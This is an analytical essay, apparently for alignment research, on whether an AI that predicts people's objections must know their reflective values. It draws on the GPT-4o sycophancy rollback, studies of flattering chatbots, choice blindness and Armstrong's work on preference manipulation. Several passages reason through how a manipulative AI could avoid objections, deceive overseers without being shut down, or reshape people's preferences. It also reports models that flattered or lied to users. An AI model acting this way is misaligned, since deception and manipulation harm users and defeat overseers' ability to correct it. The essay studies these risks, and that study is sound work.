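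The theorem seems to fit general-purpose systems better than specialised manipulators. People ask language models to draft complaints, guess which advertisement will cause offence, or play an outraged customer in a training exercise. These goals all concern objections, so a model that did well at all of them would have to predict objections even if it never manipulated anyone. It would gain this knowledge from the breadth of its tasks, and could use it if it later had something to hide.

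Real language models may still fall short of the theorem's standard, as o3 did in its games against the program with hidden values, and the theorem implies nothing about what such agents contain. Lu and colleagues also prove that an imperfect agent that chooses by its current state alone cannot meet the standard at every depth, because for any δ below 1 it does worse than δ allows on some deeper goal. So the standard is reasonable only for a limited range of goals, and the important question is whether that range includes goals about objections.

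### People as the environment

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. The newspaper's agent sees clicks, payments and emails, but cannot see whether the subscriber has noticed the grey line or is quietly resentful. The theorem also assumes that the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, whereas language models usually choose partly at random.

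Cifuentes removes both assumptions, but the limit on the error is larger. An agent that chooses at random can sometimes press left and sometimes right. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because otherwise the agent can toss a coin on every bet and nothing can be learned from its choices. With *P* = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.15 at a depth of 51 and 0.022 at a depth of 1,001, compared with 0.067 and 0.015 for an agent that doesn't randomise. The limit of 0.15 is larger than *P*, so it would not distinguish a common objection from one that never happens.

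Oddly, the result for hidden states holds even if the agent can see nothing, because the goals still refer to what is really happening. An agent that bets on "more than two objections" wins if the subscriber objects three times, even if the agent never finds out. To bet well, it must have the right value for *P*.

Cifuentes points out that this changes if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. An agent that sees nothing informative can then be perfect without knowing the probabilities. In practice, a company would find it hard to set or score a goal about unexpressed resentment, so it would score the agent on complaints. To be competent, the agent would then only need to predict complaints, so the publisher's influences X and Y, which drew the same number of complaints, would look the same to it.

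The theorem also requires the probabilities to stay fixed, but people's responses change as they learn. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, participants who saw labels responded differently to the same chatbot after only a few messages. Treating "has seen a warning" as part of a person's state makes each probability fixed again, but the number of states then grows quickly, and many of them will occur only once.

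The assumption that fits people worst is that the agent can get from any state to any other. In the proof, the subscriber receives 25 notices and must be content again before each one. If her first objection ends her trust for good, she cannot object again in the way the bets require, and the theorem as it stands does not apply.

An observer can still estimate *P* by asking the agent to bet on whether the subscriber will accept a certain number of notices in a row or object before the end. With *P* = 0.1, she accepts six notices 53% of the time and seven 48% of the time, so a perfect agent bets on acceptance for six and on an objection for seven, which again gives an estimate of about 10%. This works for one irreversible event with a fixed chance, but it does not show that the theorem holds for environments in which many things can't be undone.

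The agent could also get around the problem by sending one notice to each of 25 similar subscribers, since lost trust matters less as long as they don't talk to one another. But the agent would then need to know only how common objections are in the group, not how any particular subscriber would respond.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, study agents that see only part of their environment but can start again. They show that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must contain a model that predicts its observations. The result still holds, with a small added error, if the agent returns only to a similar situation. A chatbot comes close to such a fresh start when a new user resembles the last one, but not when the same user returns, because she remembers the previous conversation even if the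 chatbot does not.

In all these results, an observer recovers the agent's model by giving the agent different goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which task they face. Such an agent can rely only on its history, so whatever it knows about its situation must be in its memory. A chatbot adapting to a particular user is often in this position, and its predictions about her would have to depend on what it remembers from the conversation.

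### Objections as events

A system that meets the conditions, including competence at goals about objections, must contain a set of probabilities, each giving the chance that a person in a certain state will object after a certain action. Richens and colleagues claim only that these probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses them to plan or "knows" them in any deeper sense. An enormous table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem.

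The probabilities also leave out much of why things happen. Suppose a subscriber's state includes both her anger and her distrust of the newspaper. You usually can't tell from the chances of moving from one state to the next whether the anger causes the distrust or the distrust causes the anger. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which causes which, but that it would need to know more to adapt to changes in the environment itself. So a manipulator that always deals with the same sort of reader may need less understanding of them than one that moves to a new country.

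Nayebi identifies another gap that affects informed objections. An agent with the right probabilities can predict what proportion of subscribers would object if someone explained the ticked box to them, but it can't, in general, determine whether a particular subscriber who was never told and never complained would have objected if she had been told.

Suppose 10 of 100 subscribers would complain if nobody told them about the box, and 50 would complain if somebody did. If the 10 are all among the 50, then 40 of the 90 silent subscribers (44%) would have complained had they known. If none of the 10 are among the 50, then 50 of the 90 (56%) would have. The complaint probabilities are the same in both cases, so no amount of competence at the theorem's goals would distinguish them. A publisher can decide whether to hide the box using only the overall rates. It would need the finer knowledge only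 to identify which silent customers it had wronged.

Two groups of subscribers can also be equally likely to object for different reasons. One in ten people in each group might object to the ticked box, in the first group because it cost them money and in the second because the newspaper tricked them. An agent whose goals concern only whether people object can treat the groups alike. If it also aims to win people back, it has to know that a refund satisfies only the first group. This brings it closer to representing what each group cares about, although each thing it learns is still a prediction of what people will do after a given action.

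## How immediate approval differs from later judgement

What a system learns about people's responses depends on when those responses are recorded, and companies usually record them within minutes. Clicks and ratings are easy to collect and link to whatever prompted them. But people often decide later whether they mind an influence. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's praise on Tuesday may find out on Friday that it praises everybody, and by then her thumbs-up is already in the training data. A manipulator could rely on early ratings alone only if those ratings predicted later objections.

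### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the training and the tests.

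OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with a score that combines several signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

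For example, suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 7 points and a flattering one 5, while the users' ratings give them 4 and 8. If the main signal counts for 80% of the score, the frank reply wins by 6.4 to 5.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering reply wins by 6.2 to 5.8, even though nobody's opinion of either reply has changed.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. The model did well on fixed sets of questions covering areas such as maths, coding and personality. The small number of users who were given it also seemed to like it, based on a comparison of their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

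OpenAI also has experienced staff who talk to each new model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable numbers and released the model because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

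Objections followed within days. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine, and described this as "manipulation". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

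OpenAI attributes the failed forecast to user tests that lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. There are probably two more specific reasons. First, a rating usually concerns one reply, and a single compliment is pleasant, but people objected to a habit, which they could notice only after several replies or after seeing what the model had told others. Second, averages can hide a minority's strong dislike. If most users like a new version slightly more and 5% detest it, the average rating may still rise, even though 5% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time would be 25 million people.

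OpenAI has not reported whether the people who complained had earlier rated the model highly. The episode is therefore good evidence that a small group's ratings can fail to predict the public's response, and weaker evidence that individuals changed their minds. The staff who had doubts predicted the response somewhat better than the ratings did, perhaps because they knew how the company wanted the model to behave and how people feel about being fawned on. However, OpenAI described these doubts after it knew the outcome, and the same staff may well have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

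### Advice that people liked and some regretted

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how people rate conversations that may not serve them well. Their data came from Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked, and their main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They asked how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions that went against their values.

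A small language model first filtered out conversations where distortion was unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Mild ratings covered lapses such as failing to correct a minor factual error, and severe ratings covered cases such as confirming a delusion. If the rating was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting following the advice. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

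To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The table combines both samples, and some of its rates come from Anthropic's summary of the work. "Average" means the share of all rated conversations that got a thumbs-up.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings when the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings when there were signs that it happened |
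|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% | Above average | Below average |

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

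In the typical case involving actions, a user asked Claude what to say to a partner, relative or ex and sent its words unchanged. Some came back to say they regretted it. The researchers' software paraphrases users to protect their privacy, and its summary of about 50 such cases includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The last two columns describe different conversations, not the same people changing their minds. As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, the low ratings are partly a result of how harmful conversations were identified, which was often by users' expressions of regret. Someone who has just written that she regrets taking Claude's advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. So the data show that users tend to approve of a kind of conversation that some users later regret, but not how many regret it. The 0.018% is probably an underestimate,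 since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

False beliefs are harder to detect from ratings. In about 50 other cases, users adopted conspiracy theories and similar ideas that Claude had confirmed. Some ended relationships or lost money, yet most went on believing, and conversations like theirs kept their above-average ratings. These users might object strongly if they understood what had happened, but neither early nor late ratings would show that objection.

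Claude supplied the verdicts and scripts these people asked for, and was not steering them towards a goal of its own. But a system that did have such a goal would receive the same sort of ratings, and it would learn little from them about what people might come to resent.

Developers rarely train a chatbot on users' ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies and stands in for human judgement during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour replies that were helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite bad advice, then looked at which replies the preference model scored highest. Choosing replies by these scores didn't change the share of disempowering ones much, even though users had appeared to like such replies.

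### Trusting the flatterer

Experiments can establish that a reply both won approval and changed the user's judgement, which observations like these can't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in the version published in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

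People who got the flattering replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by about 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. They still viewed the AI more favourably. In the two experiments that the 2025 preprint covers, they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

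Participants called the flattering AI objective or fair about as often as others said this of the critical one. According to Stanford (2026), one reason may be that the models rarely wrote that the user was "right" and instead supported the user in neutral, academic-sounding language. When a user asked whether he was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied that his actions seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

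The experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about later objections. The critical version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat people's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so its harshness may account for some of the difference. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers' reply to a letter in *Science*, accepts the related point that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison.

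The other weakness is that the researchers collected the ratings before telling participants, at the end of the live experiment, which AI they had talked to. A second rating after that would have come close to measuring an informed objection. The preprint suggests that people's preferences may shift once they can see the flattery, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. That seems likely, but it has not been tested. In the experiment, participants gave higher quality ratings to the AI that left them less inclined to apologise, trusted it more and were more willing to return to it.

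### What people click on and what they ask for

Social media companies often learn from behaviour that does not express approval. In April 2023, Twitter chose what to show people by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. People reply to tweets that infuriate them and linger on tweets they would rather not have seen.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets Twitter selected for users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they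 wanted to see more like each one.

Overall, readers liked the tweets Twitter chose slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary). For political tweets, they liked Twitter's choices less than the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets Twitter chose expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers angrier. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than without it.

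So engagement was a fair guide to what people wanted in general but a misleading one for politics, though the gap was modest even there. The participants answered in one sitting, so their answers are more considered than clicks but don't show what they thought later.

Asking people directly also had limits. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by what that person had asked for. The re-ranked tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because there were fewer from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A reader who later learned how one-sided the selection was might object to it as well.

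### Learning from late complaints

Defenders of the rival view can accept all this and still reply that regret, complaints and cancellations are reactions too. A system could wait as long as necessary to record them and learn to avoid whatever causes them, without any idea of what people value. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant that lied, and late complaints might have prevented this. In response to the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. For recommender systems, Milli and colleagues mention the similar idea of treating the times at which people return to a site as evidence of whether its recommendations serve their deeper preferences.

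The newspaper could do this with its ticked box by splitting January's visitors at random between its two pages, keeping a list of who saw which, and comparing refunds, complaints and renewals a year later. The publisher would not need to know why any particular reader cancelled. Other reasons for cancelling should roughly balance out between random groups, so a large difference probably comes from the box. Without the list, the harm would be much harder to trace, because a reader who cancels in November has also seen a price rise and a redesign since January.

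This method works well for harms that happen often. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of the kind of regret that Sharma and colleagues found in 0.018% of conversations, a chatbot's developer would need a sample of about 17,000 conversations. To tell whether a new version had doubled the rate, the developer would need roughly 130,000 conversations with each version. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, would produce that many in a few minutes.

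Delayed feedback can also be useful when a harm can't be undone for the person who suffers it. A message may end a relationship permanently, but a chatbot that drafts thousands of such messages can learn from the early ones how to treat later users, provided some of the early users come back and complain. The GPT-4o episode was easier to correct because many users objected quickly and OpenAI could put the old model back.

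Objections are less useful to a developer when they take a long time to appear. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so regret that takes six months to appear would usually concern a version that has been replaced. That regret would still help if the new version behaved in the same way, but the developer would have to know which similarities between the versions matter.

Which signal a developer uses matters as much as how long they wait to measure it. Users may keep coming back because they are satisfied or simply because they like being flattered. In the experiments, flattered participants reported a stronger intention to return, though this may not predict what they would do. A developer who treated returning as a sign of reflective approval could still end up rewarding flattery, but after a longer delay.

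Late complaints also come only from people who have discovered that something went wrong. A system penalised for complaints can avoid the penalty by doing less harm or by doing harm that users don't recognise. In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, people who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave low marks, while people who had acted on false beliefs and still held them gave high ones. A system trained on those ratings would learn to stop writing messages that backfire, but it would have no reason to stop encouraging a delusion that lasts. Nobody has trained a system this way to see what happens, but there is an obvious risk that its manipulation could become harder to detect without the system representing anyone's objections.

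That advantage disappears when the AI can't recover from the first discovery. Suppose an AI has deceived its overseers 100 times without being caught, and they would shut it down the first time they caught it. Its record contains no objections. But if each deception carried a 3% chance of discovery, the AI would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them, so the clean record can't confidently rule out a risk that high. At 3%, the chance of being caught at some point in the next 100 is about 95%. The AI would learn of its mistake only by being shut down, too late to use the lesson. Theorems about agents that pursue long-term goals don't help it, because the main one assumes that the agent can get back to where it started.

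Feedback of any kind also leaves out things nobody has tried. Before April 2025, OpenAI had no data on how the public would react to a model as flattering as that update, because ChatGPT had never had one. The staff who worried about sycophancy had to reason from what they knew about people, who tend to feel insulted when they realise a compliment was automatic.

A language model could perhaps reason in the same way, since its training text includes many complaints about flatterers, salesmen and false friends. If it used those complaints to predict how people would respond once they understood a trick they had never met, it would be predicting informed objections, even though the complaints are themselves records of reactions, as a defender of the rival view could point out. It would then have an objection model, learned by reading about other people's experience instead of by experimenting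 on its own users.

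## From predicting objections to knowing reflective values

Suppose an AI has a very good objection model. Whether it also knows roughly what people value on reflection depends on what reflective values are and how much of them shows up in objections.

### Values as what people would endorse if they knew enough

In the influential theory set out in *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) holds that our values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions for valuing. This reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology, but people can still be wrong about their values, because their actual conditions are seldom ideal. Lewis lists several questions that the definition leaves open. Two of them, which conditions count as ideal and who "we" are, matter a lot to an AI that has to predict people.

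Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives a more concrete account of what is good for a person, which he separates from what is morally right. Something is good for a person if a better-informed version of her would want her to want it, supposing that version were about to step back into her place. The better-informed version knows everything about herself and her circumstances, can picture any outcome vividly and makes no mistakes in reasoning.

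Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, would want him to want clear liquids, so those are good for him even though he finds them unappealing.

Loeb (1995) calls full-information theories of this kind "enormously popular". He describes Richard Brandt's version, in which a desire is rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". But Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton's analysis can hardly achieve everything Railton wants from it.

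In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith added a further condition, as he recalls in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). Everyone whose desires fit together and rested on beliefs free of ignorance and error had to end up with the same basic desires. If he was right, a model of one such person's basic desires would apply to everyone. He now thinks the book's route to this theory is a dead end, though he still defends a theory of the same type.

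On any of these views, an objection model counts as a value model only if it stays accurate for people better informed than any the agent will ever meet. The best-informed person the newspaper publisher has to worry about is probably a regulator with the design files. The regulator knows how the ticked box works and why it is there, but not what a particular subscriber would have done with the money or what she will gain from a year of reading the paper. A better-informed version of the subscriber would know both, and might disagree with the regulator. The publisher's AI could be wrong forever about what she would conclude, because nobody who knows that much will contact the publisher.

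### What a perfect objection model can leave out

An objection model has to cover only the influences that the agent is considering. Suppose the newspaper's AI chooses among twelve ways of selling subscriptions and knows exactly how many readers would object to each. It may still not know whether readers would rather the paper spent its money on court reporters or foreign correspondents, or whether some would be happier reading less news, because none of the twelve options depends on this. The objection rates also show little about how much readers like each option. If 1% of readers would object to a plain reminder and 1% to a free weekend edition, the AI can't tell from those figures that people tolerate the reminder and love the weekend edition. An AI with more varied tasks would need to know more, which is why the world-model theorems apply more strongly to general-purpose systems.

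Objections also depend on what people would actually learn. Suppose a café near Lonnie's hotel puts up a sign showing a glass of milk and the words "a taste of home", because homesick tourists buy more when they see it. After someone explains this to Lonnie, he understands how the café is influencing him and why, and he orders the milk without objecting. Lonnie-Plus would still tell him not to drink it, because of a fact about Lonnie's body that would change his mind if he knew it. To predict whether Lonnie will object, the café owner needs to know that fact only if somebody, such as a doctor at the next table, is likely to tell him.

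Even a person who knows everything relevant may not say anything. In his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that someone tired, ill or in despair can see clearly what is good and lack the desire to pursue it. A subscriber who is ill may think the ticked box is a disgrace but never complain. A model that predicts complaints would make the same prediction for her as for a satisfied customer.

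People also object when someone tricks them into doing what they value. The table shows four invented cases with Lonnie.

| What happens | What Lonnie drinks | Would he object if he understood the influence? | Would Lonnie-Plus want him to drink it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The café puts up its sign | Milk | No | No |
| A waiter explains that he is dehydrated | Water | No | Yes |
| A friend pretends that the milk has gone off | Water | Yes | Yes |
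| A waiter claims, knowing it is false, that milk cures dehydration | Milk | Yes | No |

Lonnie's objections exactly match how dishonest the method is and are unrelated to what he ought to drink. An AI that knew all four objections would know that he hates being lied to, which may well be one of his reflective values, but it would not have learned anything about whether he ought to drink milk.

The table is an exaggeration, because real people also care about results. Lonnie might forgive the friend once he felt better, but he is unlikely to forgive the waiter who lied. Objections people make after seeing the results therefore contain some information about what is good for them, but it is hard to separate from their resentment of the method. In the experiment that labeled a manipulative chatbot's replies, for example, people learned about the trickery and the harmful aim together, so either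 could have lowered their opinion of the chatbot.

### Objections that the manipulator can change

In all these cases, Lonnie's objections stay the same while someone predicts them. But a manipulator can change what people object to, and in one experiment researchers did this with only a sheet of paper and some glue.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated controversies then in the Swedish news. The statements on the first page were on a loosely attached slip of paper. When people folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered a second set of statements, some of which reversed the originals. The ratings stayed in place, so a person who had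 agreed that the state should not be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should.

The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed. They counted a reversal as noticed if the person corrected it on the spot or, after hearing about the trick, claimed to have felt that something was wrong. They left out neutral answers, which a reversal doesn't change.

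Even on this generous count, 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. Three raters read transcripts of the participants' explanations without knowing their original answers, and by the raters' unanimous judgement 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

People missed reversals even of opinions they cared about. The unnoticed reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even when the original answer was at one end of the scale, 31.4% of reversals went unnoticed. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing than anyone else, though politically active people noticed more often when the statements were about current controversies than when they were about general principles.

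The trick changed what people thought they had said, and the researchers explained it to them soon afterwards. Hall and colleagues speculate that the new attitudes might have lasted without this explanation. There is some evidence of a short-term effect on preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that psychologists have found the same blindness in many kinds of choice, and that people sometimes like the swapped option more a few seconds later.

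If such changes can last, a manipulator could get someone to argue for surveillance of e-mail and then rely on her not to object to it, without having to discover people's objections and work around them. The manipulator would need to know how people react when they find their own rating beside a statement, but not whether they would favour surveillance on reflection.

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, takes this possibility to its extreme in the post *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He thinks that drugs, brain surgery, extreme propaganda and other methods could give people almost any values. He therefore expects that an AI with the task of satisfying human preferences, and the power to change them, would make them easy to satisfy.

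Armstrong considers a way to detect this manipulation. If an AI learned people's values honestly, the values people ended up with shouldn't depend much on the details of the AI's initial goal. If small changes in that goal would lead the AI to turn people into different kinds of fanatic, it is manipulating them. But he notes that this test fails if the AI turns people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests, because AIs with very different goals would all find yes-men useful.

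If an AI were surrounded by yes-men, an objection model that always predicted no objection would be perfectly accurate. But it would contain no information about what those people valued before they became yes-men.

The obvious fix is to ask what people would have objected to if the AI had never changed them. Armstrong also mentions this idea, but points out that it is unclear how to define such preferences. The theories of reflective value face a similar problem. Railton ties what is good for a person to the facts about her at a particular time. A thorough enough change could therefore alter even what her better-informed self would recommend, and the better-informed versions of her before and after could disagree about whether the change was good.

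Knowing someone's present values fairly well would not remove the temptation to change them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, include a short model of this in an appendix. Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that an AI can satisfy a reader's present preferences to the value of 50 points. It could also turn her into someone who cares only about crosswords, whom it could satisfy to the value of 100. Her life would then be worth 49.8 by her present preferences. The AI is 99% sure that her present preferences are the ones that count, and gives the crosswords the other 1%. Leaving her alone is worth 50, while changing her is worth

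0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.8 = 50.3.

So the AI changes her preferences, even though it was almost certain what she wanted and was trying to give it to her. In the model, it can also choose the new preferences, and it would look for ones that are easy to satisfy without sacrificing much of what she originally wanted. If she is bad at getting what she wants, the AI has a further reason to interfere, because it could do better by making her decisions for her.

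### Why behaviour does not settle what people want

That paper's main result is a more general obstacle to getting from an objection model to a value model. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an AI that knows what a person would do in every possible situation, including every complaint she would make. They ask whether the AI could work out what she wants from this knowledge, which is far more than any objection model contains.

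To infer a person's values from her behaviour, an AI has to split that behaviour into two parts: what she wants, and how she gets from wanting things to doing them. The second part, called her planner, includes all her biases and mistakes. But any set of wants is consistent with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. If a subscriber unticks a box that would have cost her money, she may be a sensible planner who wants to keep her money, someone who wants to lose it but gets every decision backwards, or someone who wants nothing and unticks boxes by reflex.

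Scientists usually deal with silly explanations like these by preferring simpler ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help much here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the backwards subscriber is hardly longer than the one for the sensible subscriber, because it only has to reverse her wants and her planner. The reflex subscriber is even easier to describe. Her program lists what she does, which any explanation has to reproduce, and adds that she wants nothing.

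The explanation that people would find sensible is probably the longest, because it has to specify how much of each choice is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to correct for this by the right amount in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are among the shortest, assuming a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated, since nobody has found a simple recipe for it.

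Their example with two cases is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this hand the two desires are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

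### Whether informed behaviour helps

The obvious way to find out is to show Alice Bob's cards. Suppose his hand turns out to be weaker than hers.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| She can't see his cards | Calls, expecting to win | Calls, expecting to lose |
| She sees that his hand is weaker | Calls | Folds |

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice we could tell the two Alices apart this way. The idea is the same as explaining the ticked box to a few subscribers and seeing who objects. It suggests that an AI with a good model of informed objections knows much more about people's values than one with only a reaction model.

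But it works only because we assume that people who know the facts generally do what gets them what they want. Without that assumption, Alice might want Bob to win but get confused about which hand is better whenever she sees both. She would then call in both rows. Nobody would take this explanation seriously, but no further observation could rule it out, because this Alice would behave in every situation just like one who wants money. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that rule out such explanations normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

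Lewis and Railton make this kind of assumption when they define values by what people would want under ideal conditions. Anyone who accepts such a theory can treat informed verdicts as evidence of values, and the evidence is better the closer the conditions are to the ideal.

There are two complications. The first is choosing the conditions under which people should judge. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambling, people disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. It isn't obvious whether their judgment before or after the argument is closer to ideal. The second is that, as Railton accepts, giving someone the knowledge to judge her own interests may alter those interests. He relies on the hope that the order in which she learns things does not matter in the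 end. If it does, the same person could have several fully informed selves who want different things for her.

A manipulator can ignore all of this. To avoid objections, it needs to predict that Alice will call, but it has no reason to care why. It is therefore logically possible for an AI to predict objections perfectly and be completely wrong about people's values. In practice, an AI that can predict objections may be close to knowing those values, since an AI that learned from human writing has read many examples of people judging what others really want. But it would still have to treat those judgements as correct, rather than as more behaviour to predict, and it can avoid objections without deciding whether they are correct.

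### The best case for needing to know values

The argument is stronger without the claim that every undetected manipulator must know people's values. An AI that has to steer people for years, through new situations and in front of many careful observers, can't look up how people responded last time. It has to predict their verdicts, and the simplest way to do that may be to work out what they care about.

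Some rough numbers make this more plausible. Suppose influences differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they cost people money, involve a lie or affect children, which makes 1,024 kinds of influence. With five audiences, from subscribers to regulators, the AI would have 5,120 verdicts to learn, and asking a dozen people about each would take about 61,000 interviews. If each audience's verdict depended simply on how much it minds each feature, the AI would need only 50 numbers, one for each feature and audience, and could use them to predict verdicts on combinations nobody had tried. A list of how much people mind lies, lost money and harm to children begins to look like a list of what they value.

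An AI has to predict objections more accurately when observers are careful. If it faced 500 new decisions a year and correctly predicted 99% of the time whether someone would object, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting through the year without a wrong prediction.

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, have a related argument about honesty. Some of them hope that a developer who built a powerful AI that never deceived anyone could ask it which questions the developer would regret asking. The objection is that nobody can avoid misleading people altogether, because any message will probably make some of the listener's beliefs more accurate and others less so. For example, "One euro for a month" gives a reader the right idea of the price, but may also leave her thinking that the subscription is easy to cancel or that the newspaper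 is short of readers. At most, an AI can avoid misleading people in ways they consider important, which requires it to know what they consider important.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to mislead people without getting into trouble. It can't get everything right, so it has to choose which false impressions to leave, and it will survive longer if it leaves only those that people wouldn't much mind. A very careful deceiver would therefore need much of the same knowledge as a very considerate adviser.

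This seems to me a good argument that such an AI must know a lot about what people mind. It is a weaker argument that the AI must know their reflective values, because the observers are real people who make mistakes, and the AI has to predict the mistakes too. Suppose readers object to small fees and overlook the sale of their data, although they would mind the sale more if they thought about it. An AI that relied on their reflective values would hide the fee less carefully than the sale, and be caught when they noticed the fee. Similarly, a café owner who expected Lonnie to act on the advice of Lonnie-Plus would stop stocking milk. The AI needs to know the combined effect of people's values and errors, which is all their behaviour reveals, but it doesn't need to separate the two.

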